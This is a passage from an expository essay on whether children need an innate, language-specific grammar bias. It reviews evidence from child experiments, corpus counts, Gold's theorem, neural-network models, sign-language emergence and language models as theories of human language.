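An empiricist can accept all of this. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, point out that simple English questions fit a rule that moves the auxiliary in a prime-numbered position to the front of the sentence. In "the boys are back", for example, "are" is the third word, so the rule gives "are the boys back?" No child seems to consider this rule, so children have a bias. But any learner that generalizes beyond its examples has a bias too.

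To get from here to UG, one has to add that the bias is innate and that it is specific to language. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, treat these as separate claims. A child might learn the bias from other sentences before needing it for the hard ones. It might also come from something general, such as limited memory or a preference for simple explanations. Yang and colleagues' own formulation goes straight to a bias specific to language. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, leave that question open. They ask only whether a linguistically neutral learner, one with no built-in preference for the patterns of human languages, would reach the same grammar from the same input. (Researchers now use neural networks as stand-ins for such a learner.)

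### Which "is" goes to the front?

Chomsky's favourite example is the English yes/no question. A child could turn statements into questions by fronting the first auxiliary, or by fronting the auxiliary of the main clause:

| Statement | Front the first auxiliary | Front the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The dog in the corner is hungry. | Is the dog in the corner hungry? | Is the dog in the corner hungry? |
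| The dog that is in the corner is hungry. | Is the dog that in the corner is hungry? | Is the dog that is in the corner hungry? |

The rules give the same result for the simple statement, so a child cannot learn from simple questions which rule is right. They give different results when the subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary. Fronting the first auxiliary looks like the easier rule, since it only requires going through the words until an auxiliary appears. The correct rule requires knowing that "the dog that is in the corner" is a single phrase. So one might expect some children to start with the easier rule and make the mistake it leads to.

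Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether they do. Thirty children, aged three years two months to five years eleven months, asked questions of a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character. One experimenter gave the child requests such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The other made the doll look at a picture and answer yes or no. Each child got six such requests, all with a relative clause in the subject.

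The children gave 168 responses, of which 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. But no child said anything like "Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which fronting the first auxiliary would produce. In 39 of the errors, the child used an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who's watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" In another 15, the child started again halfway, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" The remaining 13 were of other kinds.

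The extra auxiliary is a problem for the experiment because nobody can tell where the first "is" came from. The child may have copied it from the main clause, following the structure of the sentence, or from the relative clause, ignoring that structure. Crain and Nakayama also consider that the child may have put "is" in front of the whole statement to mark it as a question, much as French speakers use *est-ce que*.

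Results for sentences with "can" were less clear. Perfors and colleagues report that in 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine found six- and seven-year-olds occasionally saying things like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" Children supposedly never make this error. It seems to be uncommon, so children may still strongly prefer the correct rule, but "never" was an important part of the original claim. If children have a bias that completely excludes the wrong rule, these errors need some other explanation.

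### Gaps, islands and "wanna"

Questions that begin with words like "who" provide further cases. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", no noun follows "with", because "who" has already supplied the person. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap, and the relation between them is a filler-gap dependency. (On the Merge account, the gap is the silent lower copy.) Roughly, a filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler:

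- Good: I know who you talked with yesterday.
- Bad: I know who you talked with Mary yesterday.

A filler can be a long way from its gap, as in "I know who Sue thinks you said you talked with." But some parts of a sentence are closed to it. Linguists call these parts islands, and the rules that close them island constraints. A clause that begins with "after" is one example:

- Good: Who did he trust after seeing Jack?
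- Bad: Who did he trust Jack after seeing?

The bad sentence still makes sense as a question. He trusted Jack after seeing somebody, and the speaker wants to know who that was. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which children are sensitive to some islands from about age three.

"Wanna" contraction is stranger still. English speakers can usually shorten "want to" to "wanna", but not when the gap falls between "want" and "to":

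- Good: Who do you wanna kiss?
- Bad: Who do you wanna laugh?

The second sentence is supposed to mean "Who do you want to laugh?", where "who" refers to the person laughing. By the age of three years and eleven months, children in one study judged such sentences much as adults do, although some still make the error in their own speech.

In these cases the child has to learn that certain questions are impossible, and adults don't list them. Pullum and Scholz object that linguists may have the task backwards. If children first learned to put a gap anywhere and then had to learn the exceptions, they would need to hear about the exceptions. But if they learn each construction from examples, they may never come to accept the bad ones. Similarly, children learn that dressers have drawers and come to believe, without being told, that no dresser has a faucet.

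This is a reasonable answer for "wanna", which is one word with a few patterns of use. It is less convincing for islands, because people readily accept combinations of filler and gap that they have not met before. A theory of piecemeal learning has to explain why speakers generalise to these combinations but not to ones where the gap is inside an island.

### Gold's theorem

Some people think that mathematics has settled whether children can learn a language without being told what is ungrammatical. In 1967 E. Mark Gold imagined a learner who hears the sentences of a language one at a time. Every sentence of the language eventually turns up, and no ungrammatical one ever does. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds by eventually settling on the right language and never changing the guess. This has to work for every language in a given class, however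 the sentences are ordered or repeated.

Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. A tiny example shows why. Let every sentence be a row of *a*'s, and let the class include these languages:

- *L*₁ = {a}
- *L*₂ = {a, aa}
- *L*₃ = {a, aa, aaa}, and so on for every length
- *L*∞ = {a, aa, aaa, aaaa, …}, with no longest sentence

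Suppose that a learner succeeds on all the finite languages. A malicious teacher can then make it fail on *L*∞:

1. The teacher repeats "a" until the learner names *L*₁. This must happen eventually, because endless repetitions of "a" are a legitimate presentation of *L*₁.
2. The teacher adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner names *L*₂.
3. The teacher adds "aaa", waits for *L*₃, and carries on in the same way forever.

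Every row of *a*'s eventually appears, so the learner has received a legitimate presentation of *L*∞. But it has changed its answer infinitely often, so it has failed. The theorem also covers the class of all languages that phrase-structure grammars can generate, because that class includes every finite language and many infinite ones.

Pullum and Scholz think that people who take Gold's result as a refutation of empiricism grossly overstate what he showed. Parents do not act like the malicious teacher in Gold's proof, who waits for the learner to commit to a grammar and then changes the pattern. In 1969 James Horning assumed instead that sentences are drawn at random from a probabilistic phrase-structure grammar. He showed that a learner that weighs each grammar's simplicity against its fit to those sentences will almost certainly settle on a correct one.

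This works because a missing sentence becomes evidence. Suppose that speakers of *L*∞ say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. One sentence in eight is then longer than "aaa". The probability of hearing 100 sentences without a single longer one is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0000016$$

A learner who has heard 100 sentences and none longer than "aaa" can therefore be fairly confident that the language is not *L*∞ with those probabilities, even though nobody has said that "aaaa" is ungrammatical. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) extend the approach, proving that a learner can identify the exact process behind a wide class of languages from samples alone. Such proofs guarantee success in the long run, but they don't show that a child could learn to talk by the age of three.

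Gold's standard of success is also stricter than anything children achieve, since adult English speakers disagree about whether many sentences are grammatical. Even under Gold's conditions, the theorem requires only that the learner not consider every language in the class. Any restriction that makes the class learnable is enough, including one that comes from general limits on memory. It is also unclear whether a UG containing little more than Merge would be restrictive enough.

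### How rare are the crucial sentences?

Most of the argument about yes/no questions has been over the second premise, that the input is consistent with both rules. Chomsky said in 1980 that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering the relevant evidence. Pullum and Scholz noticed that nobody had checked this, so they went through the questions in a corpus of the *Wall Street Journal*. The fifteenth was already a relevant example: "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" They also found examples in Oscar Wilde, in the sitcom *Mork and Mindy*, and in recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina.

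They count more kinds of sentence than Chomsky did, including questions that aren't yes/no questions. One of Nina's was "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" It is evidence against the rule of fronting the first auxiliary, which would have given something like "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

Pullum and Scholz then estimate how many such sentences a child hears by the age of three. They start from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's calculation that children in American families on welfare had heard about 10 million words by that age, far fewer than children in professional families. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of those, or 750,000, would be questions. If 1% of the questions are crucial, the child has heard 7,500 of them. In *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, Sampson (2002) largely agrees with Pullum and Scholz, and regards it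 as common sense that people's languages reflect the structure of what they hear.

Legate and Yang reply that the existence of such sentences isn't enough, and that journalists don't write for toddlers. They counted the crucial sentences in all the recordings of Nina and in those of another child, Adam:

| | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
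| Crucial yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Crucial questions with "where", "what" etc. | 14 | 4 |
| Crucial questions as a share of all sentences | 0.03% | 0.02% |

To judge whether this is enough, they look for another either/or choice that children make at about the same age. Young English-speaking children often leave out subjects, and they stop at around three. Linguists have argued that they learn to do so from sentences like "There's a cat outside", where "there" fills the subject position without referring to anything. Such sentences make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. The evidence for a rule of German and Dutch word order, which children also acquire at around three, has about the same frequency. A rule of French word order has evidence in about 7% of sentences, and French children know it by eighteen months. Nina's crucial questions are about forty times rarer than 1.2%.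 (Legate and Yang set the factor of forty beside a figure of 0.068%, but that is the share of questions. The factor is right for the share of all sentences.)

Their counts are much better evidence than a newspaper, and they show that Pullum and Scholz's 1% was far too high for these two children. But the rates are not negligible over a childhood, since 2.5 million utterances would include about 750 crucial sentences at Nina's rate and about 490 at Adam's. Pullum and Scholz had already asked whether 750 would be enough, in case their estimate was ten times too high. Neither child, however, heard an example of Chomsky's own kind in nearly 67,000 sentences, and Brian MacWhinney found only one in about three million utterances addressed to children.

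The 1.2% benchmark is harder to defend. It assumes that children need about the same frequency of evidence for any either/or choice they make at the same age, whatever the choice is about. It also depends on when they have made it. Legate and Yang take three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in the Jabba experiment, but the younger half of those children formed the questions correctly only 38% of the time. (They did avoid the crucial error, which is what Legate and Yang want to explain.)

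Robert Freidin pointed out that however often a child hears sentences like "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?", they show only that fronting the main-clause auxiliary is allowed. They don't show that fronting the one in the relative clause is forbidden, so the child could conclude that either will do. A learner who treats missing sentences as evidence can infer that the second form is forbidden, as in the example with *a*'s, but only if the learner expects such sentences often enough to notice their absence.

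Critics sometimes reject the third premise too. They deny that speakers know the supposed rule, in which case there is no need to explain how children learn it. C. L. Baker claimed that English speakers reject "The student of chemistry was more thoroughly prepared than the one of physics", because "one" cannot stand for "student" alone there. Pullum and Scholz found newspapers using "one" in much the way Baker ruled out, as in "the one for gasohol", referring to a tax exemption.

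### Indirect evidence

Counting crucial sentences makes sense only if children learn each rule from its own examples. They may also learn from sentences not obviously related to the rule. The ungrammatical question "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" contains the words "who smiling", which children hardly ever hear together, while "who is" is common. Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained models that used only the frequencies of pairs and triples of words in speech to children. The models picked the grammatical version of such questions over the ungrammatical one 96% of the time.

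A child who relied on word pairs could therefore pass the Jabba test without knowing either rule. This would also fit the errors with "can", because children do hear "who run" in phrases like "people who run". But Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues found in 2008 that the success of models based on word pairs did not extend to other types of question, which adults handle easily.

Perfors and colleagues look for indirect evidence of a more ambitious kind. They ask whether a learner could discover from ordinary speech that language has phrases at all. Their learner compares whole grammars by Bayes' rule:

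$$P(\text{grammar} \mid \text{sentences}) \propto P(\text{sentences} \mid \text{grammar}) \times P(\text{grammar})$$

The last term is higher for simpler grammars. The term before it is higher for grammars that fit the sentences closely, and lower for those that spread their probability over many sentences nobody says. The best grammar is a compromise between a list of every sentence heard so far, which fits perfectly but is very long, and a grammar that allows any words in any order, which is short but fits badly.

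Phrase-structure grammars do well because they can describe noun phrases once and use that description both before and after the verb. A grammar that works strictly from left to right has to describe them separately for each position. Perfors and colleagues compared the grammars on speech to children and found that the phrase-structure grammar did better, even with only a few hours of conversation.

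The winning grammar also generated the correct complex questions, although the data contained none. A child might hear "Is the boy happy?" and "I see the boy who is smiling." If "the boy" and "the boy who is smiling" are the same kind of phrase, the second can replace the first, giving "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" The best left-to-right grammars did not generate this question.

The learner can represent phrase-structure grammars from the start, though it has no initial preference for them. It prefers simple grammars, receives words already sorted into parts of speech, and can compare entire grammars in a way that children may not be able to. Perfors and colleagues say they have shown how children could learn about phrases, not that children do learn this way. Their result leaves the argument's fourth step intact, since their learner is certainly biased. But it weakens the further inference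 that the bias is specific to language, because a preference for simple explanations that fit the data is useful for almost anything.

Berwick and Chomsky reply that work of this kind misses the original point. They assumed that sentences have phrases and wanted to know why rules refer to those phrases. A speaker who knew the whole structure of a statement could still make a question by fronting the first auxiliary. The grammars Perfors and colleagues compared cannot address this, because they generate questions directly and have no rule for turning statements into questions. If Gibson is right that nothing moves, no such rule exists and the reply is much weaker. If questions do involve movement, we still have to explain why children move the right auxiliary. Chomsky's explanation is that the syntax they are born with has no word order, so a rule cannot pick out the first auxiliary.

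## Empiricist accounts of how language is learned

Besides objecting to the poverty of the stimulus argument, empiricists need to explain how children learn language. The Bayesian learner that discovered phrases is one of several accounts they have proposed. The accounts differ in which part of language they explain and in what they take to be innate, but all of them take something to be innate.

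### Statistical learning

Speakers don't pause between words, so an infant has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can do this by tracking which syllables follow which. The quantity that matters is the transitional probability from syllable X to syllable Y:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}$$

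In one experiment, infants heard two minutes of monotone synthetic speech made of four invented words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*. Each word occurred 45 times, in random order, without pauses and never twice in a row. "Da" followed "bi" all 45 times, so the probability of hearing "da" after "bi" was 1. "Tu", "go" and "pa" each followed "ku" about 15 times out of 45, so the probability of each was about 0.33. A drop in the probability of the next syllable marks the end of a word.

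The infants then heard a three-syllable string repeated for as long as they looked at a blinking light. On average they listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and for 8.85 seconds to new arrangements of the same syllables. Infants in this kind of test tend to listen longer to what is unfamiliar, so they had evidently learned something about the order of the syllables. A second group, trained on different words, heard strings such as *pigola*, which had occurred in the stream but only across the boundary between *daropi* and *golatu*. They listened longer to these strings than to the words, by a similar margin.

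*Pigola* was also rarer than the words, so the infants might only have tracked how often each string occurred. The same researchers controlled for this in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998) by making some words twice as common as others. Strings that straddled two common words then occurred as often as the rarer words, and infants still told the two apart.

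On this account, the innate part of language learning is an ability to track such probabilities in any material. There is good evidence for this ability. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* reports that the brains of babies a day or two old respond to the boundaries in a stream of syllables. Kirkham (2002) cites experiments in which eight-month-olds learned the same statistics from musical tones and adult tamarin monkeys learned them from speech. Since tamarins share the ability, it can't by itself explain why only humans have language, but it could still be one of the abilities children use to learn it.

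Transitional probability is also less useful on real English than on *bidaku*. Timothy Gambell and Charles Yang tested a program on speech to children, putting a word boundary wherever the transitional probability dipped. Fewer than half of the "words" it found were words, and it missed more than three-quarters of the real ones. Most words that adults say to children have one syllable, and in a run of such words the probability can't dip at every boundary. The program did far better once Gambell and Yang added the assumption that each word has only one main stress. That assumption may be innate, as Yang suggests, or infants may learn it.

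Transitional probabilities also do not explain how infants generalise to new material. Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds strings like "ga ti ti", then tested them on syllables they had not heard in training. The infants distinguished "wo fe fe" from "wo fe wo", although every transition was new. Marcus concluded that they had learned a rule with variables. In *Statistical learning*, Aslin and Saffran (2025) treat generalisation as a further kind of statistical learning, in which how far learners generalise depends on how varied the examples are. They also say that a learner faces an infinite number of possible statistics and needs evolved or acquired biases to find the useful ones.

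### From phrases to schemas

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks children begin with phrases built around particular words. He thinks they are born with two general abilities, one for working out what other people intend and one for finding patterns and analogies. A child who hears "more juice" and "more milk" forms the pattern "more ___". In a diary of his daughter's speech, Tomasello found that she used most verbs in only one kind of phrase. For instance, she used "cut" only in "cut ___", but she used "draw" in several patterns. On his account, children only later notice what these patterns have in common and form a schema in which someone acts on something, with a place for any suitable verb.

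In Adele Goldberg's construction grammar, learners acquire constructions, which are pairings of form and meaning. A construction can be a word, an idiom or a whole sentence pattern. In "She sneezed the napkin off the table", the verb "sneeze" normally takes no object, but English speakers understand at once that the sneeze moved the napkin. Goldberg attributes this meaning to the sentence pattern itself.

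If early grammar depends on individual verbs, children should know more about word order with verbs they have heard often. Danielle Matthews and colleagues tested this in 2005 by describing scenes to children in sentences that ended with the verb. Two-year-olds were more likely to copy this odd order with rare verbs than with common ones. But Yael Gertner and colleagues found in 2006 that 21-month-olds who heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" looked longer at a video in which the duck was acting on the bunny. The children had never heard "gorping" before, so they seem to have had a general schema by that age. Tomasello's group answered that these children had first watched practice scenes with familiar verbs, and found that German children of the same age failed without the practice. Still, a child who can extend word order to a new verb after a few practice sentences is close to having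 an abstract rule.

A learner that forms schemas will overdo it. Melissa Bowerman's daughter said "Don't giggle me", on the model of verbs like "tickle". Usage-based theorists give two reasons why children stop, although adults seldom correct them:

- Entrenchment: each time a child hears "giggle" without an object, the child becomes more confident that it doesn't take one. "She giggled all afternoon" counts.
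- Pre-emption: the child hears "make me giggle" where "giggle me" would have expressed the same thing, and infers that people don't say "giggle me". "She giggled all afternoon" doesn't count, because it expresses something else.

Entrenchment predicts more errors with rare verbs. Patricia Brooks and colleagues found this pattern in 1999, when children were more likely to say "He vanished it" than to make the same error with the more common verb "disappear". Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg tested pre-emption in adults. English speakers say "the boy who is asleep" and avoid "the asleep boy". After hearing "the fox that's ablim", with an invented adjective, people avoided "the ablim fox" too. They did not avoid it after hearing "the fox that's ablim and proud of itself", where the speaker could have put the adjective after the noun because of the extra words.

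Nativists reply that the theory leaves out the hard part. The defence of Chomsky in Scientific American objects that usage-based theorists never specify which similarities a child can generalise over, and gives this pair:

- Good: Val is a good volleyball player, and I heard a rumor that Al is too.
- Bad: Val is a better volleyball player than I heard a rumor that Al is.

Both sentences leave out "a good volleyball player" or something close to it, and children presumably hear neither. A learner that relied on analogy might accept both. Nativists answer that clauses like "a rumor that ..." are islands for comparatives as well as questions. Goldberg explains the questions differently, arguing that such clauses contain background information and that it is odd to ask about something while treating it as background. She and Ben Ambridge found that the more a clause was in the background, the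 less acceptable people found questions about its contents. This is a serious alternative for questions, but it still has to be extended to comparatives.

Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, repeats a simple argument for the empiricist side. Generative linguists used to divide grammar into a core that comes from UG and a periphery of idioms and exceptions that children learn. Müller argues that if children can learn the irregular parts, they should be able to learn the regular parts too. This works for anything children hear examples of, but they presumably don't hear examples of the volleyball sentences.

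### The past tense

Connectionists think very little is innate beyond a network of simple units and a procedure for adjusting the connections between them. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained such a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. One set of units represented the sounds of a verb's stem, in overlapping groups of three, and another represented the sounds of its past form. Whenever the output was wrong, the program adjusted the connections slightly. Nothing in the network corresponded to the rule "add -ed".

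Children often say "came" correctly at first, then also say "comed" for a while, and finally settle on "came". The usual explanation was that they memorise "came" and then discover the rule of adding "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland's network went through the same stages without any rule, and it produced reasonable past forms for many verbs it had not been trained on.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the model in detail in 1988. Their most damaging objection was that it produced "comed" because of a sudden increase in regular verbs during training, which children don't experience. The model had first learned ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and had then received 410 more, most of them regular. It also gave some bizarre answers, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". It couldn't distinguish verbs that sound alike, such as "ring" and "wring", whose past tenses are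 "rang" and "wrung". It could also have learned to form the past tense by reversing the sounds of the stem, which no language does. Pinker's own theory is that people memorize irregular past tenses and apply a rule when they don't recall one.

Later networks removed several of these faults. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added a middle layer of units and enlarged the vocabulary gradually, and the network still produced errors like "comed" for a time. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network, of a type designed for translation, on about 4,000 verbs. It learned almost all of them and got about 99% of new regular verbs right. But when Maria Corkery and colleagues gave such networks invented verbs, copies with different random starting weights gave different answers. Even the average of many copies matched people's preferences less well than an older model that used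 rules. So a network can learn the past tense, contrary to one reading of Pinker and Prince, but the network that learned it best did not do it quite as people do.

### Systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection to connectionism, also in 1988. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "The girl loves John", and called this systematicity. It follows automatically if a mind has symbols for John, the girl and loving, and rules for combining them. But one could build a network that represents only the first sentence as well as one that represents both, so they argued that connectionism does not explain why no people understand only the first. If a connectionist responds by designing a network that behaves like a system of symbols, they argued, then systematicity is explained by the symbols, and the network is just one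 way of implementing them.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in 2018. They trained networks to follow commands such as "walk twice" and "run and look", but taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks then correctly carried out about 1% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own word meanings, so that it could do well only by learning to combine new words. It then got 82% of the items right on a test where people got 81%.

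Lake and Baroni's result refutes the strong claim that networks without built-in symbols can't be systematic. But their network learned to be systematic from a curriculum designed to reward it, so the result doesn't show that such networks are systematic by nature. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why people always are. To answer them, an empiricist has to say that a child's experience, or the evolution of the brain, produces systematicity in people as the curriculum did in the network.

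### Languages that adapt to their learners

Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue in *Language as shaped by the brain* that language is well suited to being learned by the brain because forms that are hard to learn or use die out. In their view, the only innate traits that shape language are ones that did not arise for language, such as limited memory and a way of thinking about events. Their theory predicts that the common features of languages should reflect these general limits. For example, English speakers tend to put long phrases after short ones and Japanese speakers tend to do the reverse, and each order reduces the load on memory in that language.

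They also argue that UG could not have evolved by natural selection. Languages change much faster than genes, so an arbitrary grammatical rule would not last long enough for genes to adapt to it. And once human groups had dispersed, each should have adapted to its own language, as Galápagos finches did to their own islands. But a child from anywhere can learn any language. This is a strong argument against a detailed UG that evolved step by step. It is weak against Merge, which on Chomsky's account appeared all at once and was not an adaptation to any existing language.

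Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, watched a small language adapt. They made 27 pictures, combining three shapes, three colours and three movements, and gave each a random label. The first participant studied about half of the pictures with their labels, then had to label all 27. Those answers became the training material for the next participant, in a chain of ten people. No participant knew about the chain, and many didn't notice that some of the test pictures were new.

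The labels became much easier to learn, but mostly because there were fewer of them. The four chains ended with two, four, five and four words. In one of these languages, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything moving in a spiral. In a second experiment, when a participant used one label for several pictures, the researchers showed the next participant only one of those pictures with that label. These languages kept between 12 and 23 words, and in some of them the words developed meaningful parts. In one, nearly every label had one part for the colour, one for the shape and one for the movement.

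Removing duplicates simulates the need to be understood. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes later experiments in which pairs of people used the labels to communicate. Languages with meaningful parts appeared when each pair passed its language on to a new pair. When the same pair kept communicating, the labels stayed expressive but had no internal structure.

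The participants already spoke a language whose words have parts, which could explain the results. Kirby replies with a simulation in which learners start with no language and only a preference for short descriptions, yet produce the same results. This partly answers the objection, but the simulated learners could represent rules for combining parts from the beginning, so the simulation explains why they use such rules but not where the capacity to represent them comes from.

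The mathematics behind this work has a surprising consequence. Suppose that a language can be regular or irregular, that children slightly prefer regular ones, and that one child in ten happens to hear only sentences that fit both. That child chooses the regular language, and the other nine reproduce what they hear. With one learner per generation, the probability that an irregular language is still irregular after 50 generations is

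$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

The result is the same whether the child's preference is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, so a nearly universal feature of languages may reflect a very weak bias. This result depends on children always choosing the likelier option. If the undecided child instead chose at random in proportion to the preference, a 51% preference would in the long run make only 51% of languages regular. Experiments suggest that people amplify weak biases, at least sometimes. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains of adults who passed on an artificial language with unpredictable variation. Each learner reproduced most of the variation, but it was gone by the end of the chains.

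### Home sign

Nativists rely most on children who develop language without being given one. Deaf children of hearing parents who don't sign invent gesture systems, known as home sign, to communicate with their families. These systems have fairly consistent word order and abstract grammatical categories, which the parents' gestures mostly lack. Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025), in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, conclude that the children can also create a stock of distinct handshapes, the counterpart of speech sounds, without adults to copy them from. These findings are hard to explain if children learn language by copying patterns from their input.

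Empiricists reply that the children have the gestures of hearing people as raw material, and that wanting to be understood gives them a strong reason to be consistent. They can also point to what home sign lacks. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports how Turkish homesigners described events that have both a manner and a path, such as rolling down a slope. They expressed both in a single gesture about half the time, and showed only the path in about 35% of cases. Signers of established languages regularly string such elements together. A child alone seems to develop part of a grammar. But nobody has shown that this part comes from general intelligence, and it is more than most versions of the usage-based theory would predict.

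### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Before the 1970s deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other and no common sign language. A school for special education opened in Managua in 1977. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the children began signing to each other, and every year new children learned from those already there. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, compared 30 signers from three cohorts with ten hearing people who gestured while speaking Spanish. All of them retold a cartoon, and the researchers looked at how they combined manner and path:

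| Group | Both at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing people's gestures | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

An expression can do both, so some rows add up to more than 100%. The later cohorts broke up an event that everyone sees as a whole, which the people they learned from mostly hadn't done. Some signers in every cohort also used sequences like "roll descend roll", where repeating "roll" shows that the rolling and the descending happened together. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children have learning abilities that can give language its basic structure, and that culture alone can't explain that structure.

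Kirby interprets the same history as one in which isolated children improvised, then interacted at school, and then passed on what they had developed to new learners. Kirby has tried to reproduce this process with hearing people, who watched a ball roll, spin, slide or jitter along various paths and described its motion using only their hands. They nearly always showed manner and path together. When others learned these gestures and passed them on, people in some chains of learners came to show manner first and then path. The participants already spoke a language, so they may have borrowed this pattern from phrases like "roll down".

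Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, points out that the segmentation might come from innate knowledge of grammar or from children's limited capacity to process a complex sign whole, and that the data don't show which. She also doubts that children have a universal preference for sequences, because mature sign languages express a great deal simultaneously. She predicts that Nicaraguan signers will go back to single signs, now made of separable parts. The change from the second cohort to the third is small but in that direction. Brentari, Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2024), in *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, found the first half of this pattern with other meanings. Second-cohort signers were more likely than homesigners or the first cohort to spread information about agents and number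 over several verbs.

The emergence of Nicaraguan Sign Language is strong evidence against the idea that children only reproduce the language they are given, but not against Christiansen and Chater, who expect learners to reshape a language to suit themselves.

### Sensitive periods

The first cohort still sign in something close to the old way, despite decades among younger people who don't. Senghas and colleagues infer that children could make changes that adolescents could no longer fully acquire. Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport also found an age effect when they tested Chinese and Korean speakers who had moved to the United States. Those who arrived before the age of seven judged English grammar as well as native speakers did, while the scores of later arrivals fell steadily with age of arrival until about the end of adolescence. Nativists see this pattern as a sign that language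 learning follows a biological programme with a timetable.

One empiricist reply is that adults struggle to learn a new language because they have spent years strengthening the habits of their first. This can't be the full explanation, because Rachel Mayberry found the opposite pattern among deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late. Those who had grown up hearing and speaking English before they lost their hearing did much better than those for whom sign was a first language. If old habits were the main obstacle, the second group should have done better.

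Newport's own explanation, known as "less is more", is that children's limited memory helps them find the parts of words and sentences, because they take in small pieces. Müller cites it to explain why children turn inconsistent input into regular patterns more than adults do. Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea in 1993 with a network that learned complex sentences only if its memory was limited at first, but Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks did better without the restriction. A more basic reply is that vision also has a sensitive period, as does song in many birds. Mayberry's results show that the brain needs language early, but they don't show that it contains any grammar beforehand.

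### The kind of bias and its strength

Despite their slogans, empiricists and nativists now agree that children prefer some generalisations to others before they have the evidence to decide between them. Aslin and Saffran hold that statistical learning wouldn't work without biases, some of which may have evolved. Kirby's models give every learner a prior preference, without which transmission would have nothing to amplify. Chomsky now attributes much of what he once put into UG to general principles of efficient computation.

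Empiricists and Chomsky disagree about whether any of the preferences children bring to learning concern language alone, and about how much evidence would overcome them. A child with a mild preference for rules about phrases could still learn a rule that counted words, given enough examples. Chomsky holds that no number of examples would let the child acquire that rule in the normal way.

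## In what sense a language model can be evidence about human language

Researchers can train a language model on a chosen set of sentences, which they can't do with a child, to test whether a learner needs an innate bias to learn from them. They can also look inside the model afterwards. Whether the result tells them anything about children depends on what they take the model to be. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks models are theories of human language, and better ones than Chomsky's. Chomsky thinks they are irrelevant to human language. Other researchers discuss models as proxies for a linguistically neutral learner. Futrell and Mahowald treat them as tools for working out how a system could learn and represent a grammar.

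| What the model is taken to be | If it learns a piece of grammar | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A theory of human language | The theory gains support against its rivals | This model is wrong, though a related one may be right |
| Irrelevant | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| A proxy for a neutral learner | Children may not need an innate bias to learn it | Children may need one |
| A tool | Researchers can study what made the learning possible | Researchers can vary the data or the design and try again |

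### Piantadosi's argument

Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Generative linguists claimed that no learner could acquire the core of a grammar from examples without innate constraints on possible grammars.
2. Engineers built none of those constraints into language models.
3. Models trained only to predict text have nevertheless learned most of the grammar that linguists care about.
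4. So the constraints are not necessary for learning it.
5. The best theory of language is the one that predicts it best, and nothing in generative linguistics predicts it nearly as well as these models.
6. So the models are better theories of human language than Chomsky's, and they refute his approach.

Steps 1 to 4 dispute a claim that something is impossible, and one success is enough to refute such a claim. Generative linguists did make claims of this kind. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ben Ambridge recalls Pinker's 1979 argument that children couldn't learn grammar from the distribution of words. A child who heard that people "must fish", "eat fish" and "eat rabbits" would supposedly conclude that they "must rabbits". Language models learn from the distribution of words and don't make this mistake. Ambridge calls them an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire grammar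 without starting from abstract rules and categories. In 2024, he and Liam Blything further argued, like Piantadosi, that models are theories of language. They reported that an OpenAI model's predictions for sentences like "Someone laughed the man" correlated with people's ratings at about 0.9.

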